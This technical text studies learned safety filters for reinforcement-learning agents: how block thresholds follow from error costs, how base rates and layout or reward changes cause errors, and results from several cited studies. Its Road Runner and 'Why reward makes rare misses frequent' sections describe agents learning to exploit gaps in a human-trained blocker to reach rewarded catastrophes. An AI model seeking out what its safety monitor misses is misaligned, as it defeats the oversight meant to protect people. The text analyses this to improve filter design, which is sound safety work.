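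p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any action whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. It should therefore block an action that is 99.8 per cent likely to be safe. Elkan (2001) derived a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

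Elkan also warns against inconsistent accounting. A well-known set of loan data assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, so both should have the same cost. An emergency stop likewise takes just as long when it is justified. Suppose every block costs K, the harm costs H, and the fallback controller leads to the same harm with probability q. Passing the action then costs pH on average, and blocking it costs K + qH, so blocking is cheaper when

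p − q > K / H

Suppose that, for the car on the motorway, a stop costs 1 in lost time, a crash costs 1,000, and one hard stop in 200 leads to a rear-end collision. The expected cost of braking is then 1 + 1,000/200 = 6, so the filter should brake only when the risk of crashing by driving on exceeds 0.006. If that risk is 0.003, driving on has an expected cost of 3, and a filter with a threshold of 0.001 would double the expected cost by braking.

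This comparison with the fallback matters most when every option is risky. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares two kinds of shield in a state where the safest available action has a 25 per cent risk. In its example, a shield with an absolute threshold allows any action with a risk of up to 40 per cent, while one whose threshold is relative to the safest action allows up to 55 per cent. The thesis concludes that the agent should take the safest action in such states.

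Costs also determine whether a filter is worth having. The filter from the previous section has 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Assume again that a false alarm costs 1 and a missed danger costs 1,000. If one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe, then over 100,000 proposals the filter prevents harm worth 990 on average, but causes about 1,000 false alarms, at a cost of 1,000. The agent would do very slightly better without it. If one proposal in 166 is unsafe, the filter prevents about 600 times as much harm as its false alarms cost.

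*RESCUE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for monitors that check robots for signs of failure. For policies that performed well, none of the monitors had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening, even with thresholds chosen to minimise cost. In tests with weakened policies, which failed more often, one monitor had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six cases. The reduction was largest where the policy failed 34 per cent of the time.

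### Where the cost rule fails

The rule needs a calibrated risk estimate, in which about one in a thousand actions scored 0.001 is unsafe. A discounted safety critic does not provide this. In the equation used by Srinivasan and colleagues, a catastrophe that is sure to happen in k steps scores γ^k. With γ at 0.9, a catastrophe 66 steps ahead scores 0.00095, so a filter with a threshold of 0.001 lets the agent continue towards it. A filter that relies on a learned model can also be overconfident. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that an optimistic model may predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and so delay the intervention.

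Calibration is hard to check at such low risks because unsafe examples are rare, but it matters less if the filter ranks actions correctly. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank examples well. He suggests finding by experiment which raw score corresponds to the desired risk.

The harm from each error may be unknown or vary by action. If a collision is somewhere between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold lies anywhere from 0.01 to 0.0001. A car's filter should use a lower threshold at high speed than at walking pace, because a fast crash does more damage.

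Finally, the rule treats each decision separately. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.0009 risk of harm, never reaches a threshold of 0.001, yet it has a 59 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. If costs simply add up, allowing each action still has a lower expected cost than blocking it, but a designer who promised to keep the total risk below 10 per cent has broken that promise. Likewise, refusing the same safe step 100 times costs 100 instead of 1, which raises the threshold for that step from 0.001 to 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

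Heck and colleagues show that a per-step limit can fail to control total risk. In a simulated power-management task, they tested a shield that blocks any action adding more than a set amount of risk. It allowed every action the reward-seeking agent proposed, and the agent reached a forbidden state 47.9 per cent of the time, as often as with no shield. They then built shields that use the agent's history to limit total risk. One of these, built from the agent's logged behaviour, allowed 79.2 per cent of actions under a 1 per cent limit, 84.8 per cent under a 5 per cent limit and 90.8 per cent under a 20 per cent limit. It stayed within all three limits, but it relies on an exact model of the environment.

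They also prove that when some risk is allowed, no shield, even one with a perfect model, can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with any agent that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with one fatal action and one safe action, and the designer accepts a 50 per cent risk of death. An agent that would take the fatal action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that would take it only in the right room. An agent that would take it in both rooms is certain to die. The shield observes only which room the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, the third agent exceeds the limit. If it blocks the fatal action in either room, it interferes unnecessarily with one of the first two agents.

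### Capping missed dangers instead

When designers can't quantify the harm, they can set a maximum miss rate and then minimise false alarms. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. For a filter that produces a risk score, the designer picks the highest threshold that keeps misses within the cap. A threshold that just meets the cap on a sample of unsafe actions can still exceed it in truth, as happened in a simulation reported in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). A statistical guarantee requires a safety margin and enough data. A formula in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) implies that a designer who wants to be 95 per cent sure of missing at most 1 per cent of dangers needs at least 299 unsafe examples not used in training.

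Choosing a cap on the miss rate still implies a judgement about how many extra false alarms are acceptable to catch one more hazard. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold of their separate-encoder filter for seven different caps, on data in which 16.8 per cent of actions were hazards. Assuming the actual miss rates equalled the caps, one can calculate from their results how many extra false alarms each tightening of the cap produced per extra hazard caught.

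| Cap on missed hazards | Rise in share of safe actions refused | Extra false alarms per extra hazard caught |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | 2.8 points | 1.4 |
| From 10% to 5% | 4.2 points | 4 |
| From 5% to 2% | 4.7 points | 8 |
| From 2% to 1% | 4.4 points | 22 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | 4.2 points | 42 |
| From 0.5% to 0.2% | 3.3 points | 54 |

A designer who chooses a 1 per cent cap over a 2 per cent one therefore treats a missed hazard as at least 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio depends heavily on the base rate of hazards. If only one action in 100,000 were a hazard and the filter's error rates stayed the same, choosing the 1 per cent cap would add about 440,000 false alarms for each extra hazard caught.

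A cap on the share of unsafe actions missed does not depend on how common those actions are. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a worked example in which missing one class matters more than missing the other, as missing unsafe actions does for a filter. When the less important class was twice as common, a threshold set to miss at most 5 per cent of the important class still missed 5 per cent, while the threshold that minimised total errors missed 25.7 per cent.

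Designers can also cap false alarms. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that removes risky candidate words as a language model writes. The method sets the threshold so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of the texts that would have been harmless anyway. For blockers, Saunders and colleagues suggest a less formal compromise in which the designer starts with a very low threshold and raises it until the agent can learn the task.

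### Correcting for a new base rate

A filter's risk estimates depend on how common unsafe actions were in its training data. Let b be that base rate, and let L be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often unsafe actions produce a given input than safe actions do. Bayes' rule gives

p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b)

Under label shift, the base rate changes from b to b′ but L stays the same. The correct odds are then the old odds multiplied by b′ / (1 − b′) and divided by b / (1 − b). Elkan proved an equivalent formula, which lets engineers correct a trained classifier's output without retraining it.

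Engineers often weight safe and unsafe examples equally in training, as Saunders and colleagues did for two of their three blockers. In that case b is 0.5, so the classifier's raw output s satisfies s / (1 − s) = L. The cost rule then becomes

s / (1 − s) > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b′) / b′

With costs of 1 and 1,000 and one unsafe proposal in 166, the right-hand side is 165/1,000, so the filter should block when s exceeds 0.14. With one unsafe proposal in 100,000, the right-hand side is about 100 and the threshold rises to 0.99. These thresholds are only an illustration, because both base rates come from Pong, where the blocker did not use equal weighting. At the lower base rate, an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 on the raw output would block actions with a true risk as low as one in 100 million.

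The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to get one without new labels. If the filter's recall r and false-positive rate f are known from earlier tests, and it now judges a share B of all proposals to be unsafe, then

b′ = (B − f) / (r − f)

If a filter with r = 0.99 and f = 0.01 flags B = 1.59 per cent of proposals, the estimated base rate is about one unsafe proposal in 166. The method is much less useful when unsafe proposals are very rare, because the estimate then depends on a tiny difference between B and f. At one unsafe proposal in 100,000, engineers who believe that f is 1.01 per cent when it is really 1.00 would get a negative estimate.

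All of this assumes that unsafe actions still look as they did in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses the example of a disease outbreak, in which more patients are ill but the illness looks the same in each of them. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, may find new kinds of unsafe action. Saunders and colleagues saw this in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment earned extra points. After 16 million frames, the agent had learned to get itself killed by running along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting there for the coyote, which an early version of the blocker failed to prevent.

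Suppose an equally weighted blocker gives such an unfamiliar action a raw score of 0.5. It would block the action at the threshold of 0.14 but allow it at 0.99. A designer who raises the threshold because the agent rarely proposes familiar dangers therefore removes protection against new ones. By then, the agent has also had longer to find them. Checking for new dangers with fresh labels is slow at that stage. Saunders and colleagues estimate that collecting 120 catastrophes would take 110 days of labelling if they occur once in 100,000 observations, compared with about four hours if they occur once in 166.

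### What moving the threshold cannot fix

Lowering the threshold keeps every existing block and adds new ones, so it cannot increase missed dangers or reduce false alarms. To reduce both errors, engineers have to change how the filter ranks actions, using more informative inputs, better features or better data.

Mootz and colleagues compared filters with different inputs, each with misses capped at 2 per cent. A filter that received only the ball's position and speed rejected 55.6 per cent of safe actions, because it had no information about the block. Adding the block's exact position reduced this to 25.9 per cent. The filter using the separate image encoder rejected 16.1 per cent, presumably because the encoder's training on safety labels had already picked out the relevant features. Adding safety labels to the training of the planner's own model did not help, and the filter using that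 model rejected 31.8 per cent.

Distribution shift can make both false alarms and missed dangers more common. After the lava in the grid moves, for example, the filter that receives only coordinates gives the new fatal moves the same low scores as harmless ones, so no threshold can separate them.

Shift can also make the scores of safe and unsafe actions overlap more without making them useless. Suppose safe actions score 0 on average and unsafe ones 3, with both sets of scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the filter blocks actions that score above 1.5, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 6.7 per cent. If a shift moves the averages to 0.5 and 2.5, both rates rise to 15.9 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 1 brings the false-negative rate back to 6.7 per cent, but the filter then blocks 30.9 per cent of safe actions.

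## When the layout changes

A filter can classify every training example correctly without learning what makes a move dangerous. In the maze used by Mootz and colleagues, a filter could predict most wall collisions from the ball's position and speed alone, because the walls never moved. If the walls were rearranged, that filter would both raise false alarms and miss dangers, like the coordinate-only filter in the lava grid.

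Varying the layout during training should discourage this shortcut. How well that works depends on how many layouts the designers use and whether those layouts resemble the ones the agent will meet later.

### Too few layouts, or the wrong kind

Suppose the lava and the goal can occupy any two cells in the five-by-five grid, which gives 25 × 24 = 600 layouts, and the filter receives a picture of the grid. The agent stands next to the lava in 1,840 of the possible pictures, and training on 100 layouts covers about 307 of these. A filter that has learned not to let the agent step onto lava handles all 1,840 correctly, while one that has memorised its training examples recognises only about one in six. Neither filter makes mistakes on the training layouts, so the designers can't use those layouts to tell which one they have.

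Training for longer on the same 100 layouts doesn't help much, because each new visit to the same cell beside the same lava only repeats an earlier example.

With few training layouts, the filter can also rely on incidental features. If the goal is in a different place in each of ten layouts, its position identifies the layout, and the filter can predict danger by memorizing where the lava is in each one. If a new layout has the goal in one of those ten places but the lava somewhere else, the filter blocks harmless moves and allows fatal ones. With enough training layouts, the same goal position appears with the lava in many different places, so it no longer predicts where the lava is.

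Training on more layouts of the same kind doesn't remove every shortcut, though. Suppose the lava is always in one of the nine inner cells during training, but in one of the 16 outer cells after deployment. The rule "moves onto the outer ring are safe" is then true in every training layout. A filter that has learned this rule misses every fatal move in the new layouts, and training on more layouts of the old kind wouldn't correct it.

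A learned filter can fail on a new layout because its designers trained it on too few layouts from the right family, or because they deployed it on a different family. Testing on new layouts from the training family measures only the first problem. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a chessboard. If the training goals are always on black squares, a goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by interpolating between goals it already knows. A goal far outside the training region requires extrapolation.

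Changes in appearance can mislead a filter in the same way as changes in position. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes camera-based filters that are given the safety rule in words, and tests them on objects, colours and shapes that were not in their training. Performance varied across the new scenes. In a block-stacking task, the filter did best when only the colours changed, which suggests that it relied less on colour than on other visual features.

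### Unseen maps from the same family

Kenton, Filos and colleagues studied the first problem in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019). They used five-by-five grids much like the example above, each with one lava cell and one goal. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava, and ran out of time after 50 steps. They drew the training and test maps at random from the same distribution. The rules of movement and the rewards never changed, and the agents could not learn during testing.

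The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained them until their performance on the training maps stopped improving. Even after training on 1,000 maps, the agents sometimes failed to reach the goal on unseen maps, and when they failed, they often ended up in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time. Kenton and colleagues cite *A study on overfitting in deep reinforcement learning* (2018), in which agents in similar grids generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 maps.

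They then tried several ways to reduce the number of catastrophes. One was a blocker, a second network that predicted whether an action would lead into lava. During the agent's training, the system stored every state and action and whether the action led into lava, so no human had to label anything. The blocker learned from these records after the agent's training had finished. At test time, the agent took its highest-ranked action that passed the blocker. If none passed, the episode ended.

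The other main method was an ensemble of nine DQNs, trained separately for the same job from different random starting settings. The agent chose the action with the highest average estimate. In one test map, one of the nine DQNs rated moving left into the lava highest, but a different move had the highest average. The blocker also blocked the move left.

Most of these methods, including the blocker, led to fewer catastrophes on unseen maps than plain DQN. But with more than 100 training maps, the agent with the blocker solved fewer test maps than plain DQN did. Kenton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the blocker had too high a false-positive rate and stopped some agents before they could reach the goal.

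Their setup makes this explanation more likely than they claim. In these grids, entering the lava ends the episode, so a correct block only replaces a move that would have kept the agent from reaching the goal. The blocker can therefore turn a solved map into an unsolved one only through a false alarm. If the agents with and without the blocker were otherwise equally good, false alarms must account for the loss.

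The paper doesn't explain why the loss appeared only above 100 maps, but the base rate may be the reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poorly trained agent dies on 30 of 100 test maps and solves the other 70. A blocker prevents 24 of the deaths, and half of the rescued agents go on to reach the goal, which adds 12 solved maps. If false alarms spoil one in ten of the maps the agent would have solved, the blocker loses 7, and the total rises from 70 to 75. Now suppose a better-trained agent dies on 10 maps and solves 90. The same blocker adds 4 solved maps and loses 9, so the total falls from 90 to 85. The blocker is equally accurate in both cases, but with the better agent it has fewer deaths to prevent and more successes to spoil.

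Kenton and colleagues say that in a real setting, avoiding catastrophes matters much more than solving most maps. But the blocker in their illustrated example has a threshold of 0.5, which by the rule in the previous section is correct only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed danger.

The researchers tested agents that could see the whole map and agents that uncovered it as they moved, seeing only the three-by-three area around them. Agents with the full view solved more of the maps not used in training, but the catastrophe results were similar. One likely reason is that both kinds of agent could see lava one step away, so the full view gave no extra information about immediate danger.

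### When harm follows several steps later

Kenton and colleagues repeated the study in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must reach a coin on the right. They removed every obstacle except lava. They trained five agents independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm, on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, then combined the five by majority vote or by averaging their preferences. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes on unseen levels compared with a single agent, although there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

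They suspect that the delay between action and harm explains the difference. In the grid, the agent enters the lava on the same step as the mistaken move, whereas in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later. Once it is in the air, nothing it does can prevent the fall. Before jumping, it has to judge where it will land, which depends on the width of the gap, its own speed and what lies on the other side. A new level can combine these in ways that the training levels did not.

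A blocker trained on next-step labels, like the one in the grid, would learn to reject actions taken in mid-air rather than the jump itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their blocker. In CoinRun they tested ensembles and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network) but no blocker, so their result there is evidence about ensembles of agents and only indirectly about filters.

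The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because CoinRun differs from the lava grid in its learning algorithm, its much larger images, the number of networks in the ensemble and the range of training levels. Adding only a delay to the lava grid would be a better test.

Next, the researchers asked whether the five agents could at least give warning. Each agent had a value function, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. For each state, they computed

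U = α × μ + β × σ

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. The standard deviation is large when the agents disagree, which may happen more in situations unlike their training levels. The system predicts a catastrophe when U crosses a threshold. The researchers drew ROC curves for these predictions from data on 1,000 unseen levels.

After training on 10 levels, using the disagreement as well as the mean gave better predictions of a catastrophe on the next step than using the mean alone. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead, and less again when the agents had trained on 25 levels. Predicting that far ahead was also much harder overall. The researchers take this as support for their view that delay is the difficulty, but the support is weak because the near future is usually easier to predict than the distant future.

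They propose using the signal to call for human help. However, the signal is most reliable one step before the agent lands in the lava, when the agent is already in the air and it is too late for an ordinary intervention such as taking over the controls. A warning early enough to prevent the jump would have to come from the longer prediction window, where the signal is weaker.

### Hazards moved from the centre to the edge

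Moeini and colleagues built a benchmark for the second problem, deployment on a different family of layouts. The agent starts in the middle of the map. In training, the chance that a hazard or goal appears at a given place is proportional to exp(−αd), where d is the distance from the centre, so it falls with distance. In testing, the chance is proportional to exp(αd), so it rises with distance. They prove that the overlap between the two families shrinks to zero as α goes to infinity.

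At moderate values of α, the training and testing families still overlap. On a nine-by-nine grid with α at 0.5, a single random placement falls on one of the 37 innermost squares 72 per cent of the time in training and 23 per cent in testing. Hazards near the edge are uncommon in training but do occur, so this change is milder than the one from inner to outer cells described above.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety filter and tested it on this benchmark. In one task, SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves on a grid and knows its own position but can't see the goal or the hazards. One example map has 25 hazards on 81 squares, and each step onto a hazard adds a safety penalty of 1. Two other tasks use simulated robots, Point and Car, which also have no sensor for obstacles. In all three tasks, the agent has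 to discover the layout by running into things.

They can do this because the agent's network takes the record of its earlier steps and episodes on the same map as an input. If the record shows that a certain square was costly, the network can avoid it in the next episode without any change to its parameters. The filter uses the same record. It consists of four safety critics and uses the highest of their cost estimates. Kwon and colleagues call the filter a shield, but it doesn't use its learned model of the environment when choosing actions. That model only helps to shape the critics' inputs during training.

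The user sets a cost budget for each episode. Let B be the part of the budget still unspent and Q the predicted future cost of an action. The filter multiplies the probability that the task policy gives the action by

exp(−max(0, Q − B))

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose B is 2 and the task policy chooses between going right, with probability 0.8 and a predicted cost of 5, and going up, with probability 0.2 and a predicted cost of 1. Going up fits the budget and keeps its weight of 0.2. The weight of going right falls to 0.8 × e⁻³, or about 0.04. After rescaling, the agent goes right only 17 per cent of the time. In the experiments, the filter was somewhat more lenient, because it compared the predicted cost with 1.25 or 1.5 times the unspent budget.

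This filter discourages a risky action but doesn't forbid it. Kwon and colleagues also tried a version that removes every action over the limit and got similar results in most tasks.

The baseline for the filtered agent is SCARED, the earlier agent by Moeini and colleagues, which has learned to respect a budget but has no filter. Both agents trained on centre layouts and were then tested on 100 edge layouts. The table gives the change in cost and return relative to SCARED.

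| Task | Cost per episode, once the filtered agent has the lower cost | Cost per episode, all episodes and budgets | Total return, all episodes and budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | −47% (from the start) | −44% | +54% |
| Point | −25% (from episode 3) | −2% | +36% |
| Car | −20% (from episode 2) | −1% | +10% |

In SafeDarkRoom, the average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87 hazards per episode. For Point and Car, the filtered agents had higher costs than SCARED in the first one or two episodes, which offset nearly all of the later reduction. They earned more return for about the same total cost. Early collisions matter little in a simulation, but a real robot that has most of its collisions while learning the layout may break before it benefits.

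The filter was only partly responsible for the SafeDarkRoom result, because its agent also had extra training in predicting the environment. In a separate comparison, an agent with this extra training but no filter had an average cost of 2.00 and a return of 0.81. Adding the filter lowered the cost to 0.92 and raised the return to 0.90. Keeping the filter but removing the extra training gave a cost of 1.75, slightly worse than SCARED's 1.66. The filter therefore reduced cost only when its critics had good inputs.

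Kwon and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the agent can be over budget on the next step, as estimated by the critics. The limit depends on the action's margin (the unspent budget minus the action's predicted cost) and on error terms for the critics and the learned model. The proof does not guarantee that an agent using the filter stays within its budget. In a related check on SafeDarkRoom, the predicted cost was too low on about 28 per cent of steps, compared with the next step's actual cost plus the critics' estimate of the cost from there on.

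An agent that learns the layout from a record faces another shift, because the record keeps growing. Kwon and colleagues trained the Point and Car agents on records of about 20 episodes, then let them continue for 100 on an unchanged map. Point's cost per episode had risen from 1.7 to 11.5 by the last episode. Car's return fell from 0.91 at episode 20 to 0.04 at episode 50. Both agents got worse even though the researchers had limited the input to the most recent 1,500 steps, the same length as in training.

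A filter can also do badly when the family stays the same. In another task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had to adapt to target speeds that were new but within the training range. The filter cut the robot's cost by 81 per cent and its return by 39 per cent. For about one decision in five, none of the eight actions the filter considered fitted the budget, even though the agent had not yet exceeded it. Kwon and colleagues point out that the learned model's predictions were least accurate in this task, which may have made the filter too cautious.

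All of these comparisons evaluate different methods on the same test layouts. For the navigation tasks, they show that the filtered agent handles edge layouts better than SCARED does, but not how much worse either does on edge layouts than on centre layouts.

### A wall missing from training

A different approach is to give the filter inputs that keep their meaning when the layout changes. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) did this for a simulated robot that moves through a maze. Their safety critic's inputs include the direction and distance of the nearest wall and the speed at which the robot is approaching it, but not the robot's position. Moving quickly towards a nearby wall is dangerous in any maze.

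If the robot isn't moving towards the nearest wall, the filter passes the proposed action. Otherwise the critic estimates the risk. If the risk is moderate, the filter looks for a similar but safer action. If the risk is high and the robot is very close to a wall, a fallback controller takes over. The critic first learned from recordings that included deliberate collisions, then kept updating while the filter ran in the training maze. Chen and Nan then added a new wall and tested the filter without retraining it.

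| Maze | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per episode | Reached the goal | Reached it without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 65.3% | 18.5 | 82.0% | 34.0% |
| Original | Yes | 41.3% | 10.6 | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| New wall | No | 70% | 13.6 | 90% | 30% |
| New wall | Yes | 44% | 6.5 | 94% | 56% |

The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision by 37 per cent in both mazes, so there is no sign that the new wall made it less effective. But the evidence is limited. The test used only one new wall, and the results with that wall could have come from as few as 50 episodes per row. In that case, the true collision rate with the filter could plausibly be between 30 and 58 per cent. The unfiltered robot also reached the goal more often with the extra wall than without it, so the two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways. With the filter on,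 the robot still collided in more than 40 per cent of episodes.

Chen and Nan also tested the filter by forcing the robot towards danger for five steps and then returning control. Collisions occurred in 78 per cent of episodes without the filter and 66 per cent with it.

The new wall was an easy case because the simulator calculated the exact direction and distance of the nearest wall, old or new, so the filter never had to recognise it. A robot with a camera would have to recognise the wall, and an error would give the critic a wrong distance. Chen and Nan expect the method to work best where such measurements are reliable.

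Describing only the nearest wall also leaves out part of the layout. Suppose the robot moves along a wall 10 centimetres to its left, towards another wall 15 centimetres ahead. It isn't approaching the nearest wall, so by the rule above, the filter passes the action. The filter starts to assess the risk only when the wall ahead becomes the nearest, which may be too late at high speed. This would happen more often in a layout with many tight corners than in one with long corridors.

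Results from the original mazes suggest that the best kind of intervention also depends on the layout. Chen and Nan tested the small corrections and the fallback controller separately. In a medium-sized maze, the fallback controller did better, with collisions in 42 per cent of episodes compared with 46 per cent for corrections. In the large maze, corrections did better, with collisions in 46 per cent of episodes compared with 51 per cent for the fallback controller. Chen and Nan attribute this to the large maze's more complex corridors, where the robot spends longer at moderate risk before the fallback controller takes over, giving early corrections more time to work.

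*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports another case in which learned filters transferred well. When the obstacles had sizes not used in training, the robot's success rate with the learned filters fell by at most two percentage points. The success rate fell to 45 per cent with a comparison filter based on an exponential control barrier function, a mathematical rule for keeping a system within safe limits. The method's main limitation is that it assumes obstacles don't move.

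Chen and Nan let the critic update while the filter was running in training. When the filter prevents a collision, the training data contain a dangerous-looking state with no collision after it, and Chen and Nan warn that the critic may gradually learn to underestimate the danger of such states. They kept some of the original recordings, including real collisions, in every training batch so that the critic would not forget them.

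Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Chen and Nan report false-positive or false-negative rates. Kwon and colleagues give costs and returns, and Chen and Nan give collisions and successes, so their results don't show how many safe actions either filter blocked or discouraged in the new layouts. Chen and Nan say they can't claim that each intervention prevented a collision, because they observed only the action the robot took. They could have checked by restoring the simulator's state at each intervention. In a robot-arm task, they already restored the state at the start of each run to compare the robot with and without the filter.

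## When the reward or the agent changes

Unlike moving the lava, changing the reward or the agent does not change which moves are fatal. A learned filter may still be unsafe to reuse, because it can depend on the old task through its training data, its assumptions about what the agent does next, and the source of its labels.

### How a new reward causes errors

A new reward can lead the agent into situations the filter's training data did not cover. In the lava grid, a filter trained on data from the agent that goes up the left edge and along the top has no examples from beside the lava. If the designers put a prize in the cell just below the lava, the new agent spends much of its time there, and the filter may block safe moves, pass fatal ones, or both.

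A new reward can also make a safety critic's predictions wrong. For example, a critic trained on the car that brakes only 2 metres from the wall predicts a crash even when the car is 20 metres away. If a new reward produces a policy that brakes in time, the filter still stops the car at 20 metres, which is now a false alarm.

In the reverse case, the old policy was careful and the new one is reckless. This doesn't have to lead to missed dangers, at least in a deterministic system. Any state from which the old policy can still avoid a crash is recoverable, because the old policy is an available controller. If the critic is accurate, the filter keeps even a reckless agent safe by handing control back to the old policy whenever it rejects an action.

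That protection can fail if the filter, like Srinivasan and colleagues' filter, only chooses among actions the new agent proposes. Suppose the filter draws 100 candidate actions from the new policy, which picks the brake with probability 0.01 on each draw. The chance that none of them is braking is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Finally, the labels may come from the old reward. Suppose the designers label every move with a negative reward as unsafe, and the old reward penalised both the lava and the bottom right corner, which was a harmless dead end. The filter learns to block both, so the agent can't reach a new goal in that corner. Retraining the filter on the new reward could make things worse. If the new reward gives more for a treasure in the lava than it deducts for entering the lava, the same rule labels the fatal moves "safe".

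Designers can avoid this problem with any kind of filter by defining harm separately from the reward. Saunders and colleagues used human judgement to define harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues used a signal that marks failures such as falls. The other two problems depend on how the filter works.

| Filter | Errors in newly visited states | Errors from assuming the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker trained on immediate harm | Possible | No |
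| Safety critic that assumes the old task policy continues | Possible | Possible |
| Safety critic that assumes the safest later actions | Possible | No |
| Shield that simulates the new task policy with a learned model | Possible where the model is inaccurate | Only through a safety critic that extends the look-ahead |
| Shield that assumes the safest later actions and has an exact model | No | No |

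### The blockers in Pong and Road Runner

Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of a filter with new agents. They had trained their Pong blocker on human oversight of a single agent, which used a standard learning algorithm called A3C. They then attached the blocker to A3C agents with different networks and settings, to an agent with a different algorithm, and to a "catastrophe loving" agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden strip in another version of Pong. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

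Pong was an easy case because whether the paddle is about to enter the strip depends on little more than its position and its next move. An agent can't discover an unfamiliar way to enter it. The catastrophe-loving agent also received its special reward only during earlier training. The test therefore shows that the blocker could handle an agent that starts out seeking catastrophes, but not whether it could handle one that keeps earning reward for them.

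The agent had that lasting incentive in Road Runner. The researchers counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe, but a well-timed death sends the player back to repeat part of the level. The agent can score more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. An early blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and at first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames, the agent found the top-corner version described earlier and began dying almost as often as an agent without oversight.

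The researchers suspect that the blocker failed because the top of the screen looks different from the places where deaths occurred in its training data. Labelling mistakes probably contributed too, because the label corrections described earlier cut average deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001 without adding any new frames. The rate without oversight was 0.005.

### Why reward makes rare misses frequent

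In this set-up, the agent receives a penalty when the blocker stops a proposed action, but not when the blocker misses a dangerous one. Training therefore teaches the agent to avoid the deaths that the blocker recognises and to seek any missed death that earns points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 ways to die and the blocker stops 999 of them. An agent that tries all of them equally often gets past the blocker in 0.1 per cent of its fatal attempts. Now suppose the one missed death earns a reward, and each training update raises the odds of choosing it over the others by 10 per cent, while the blocker stays the same. The miss rate rises to about 1 per cent after 25 updates, 50 per cent after 73 and 99.9 per cent after 145.

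If the blocker misses an action that lowers the agent's score, training should make the agent less likely to repeat that action. The Road Runner results fit this account. The death rate spiked a few times before the agent found the exploit, and Saunders and colleagues take these spikes as further failures of the blocker. Reward was low during the spikes and the deaths didn't persist, whereas the later deaths, which raised the score, did.

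The researchers compare the agent's exploration to a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that fool a classifier. In preliminary experiments, an agent had found different adversarial examples for an even earlier version of the blocker. The blocker's miss rate on one agent's proposals can therefore be far lower than its miss rate on a later agent's, if any of the dangerous actions it misses earns reward.

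### Shift from the agent's own learning

The agent's proposals also change when there is no exploit to find. In Pong, catastrophic proposals became rare after about 200,000 frames but never stopped. Saunders and colleagues traced the remaining ones to forgetting by comparing four versions of the agent. Some versions no longer learned, and some always chose their highest-ranked action instead of choosing partly at random.

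| | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Some random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the highest-ranked action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions whether or not it chose its actions randomly, but removing the randomness alone didn't help. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. An evaluator who samples the agent's proposals at one moment may therefore get a base rate that is soon badly wrong.

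### What new labels cost

If the filter no longer fits the agent's behaviour, the designers can collect new labels. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of labelled catastrophes the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds and N was 120. These values give the four hours and 110 days mentioned earlier for an untrained and a trained agent.

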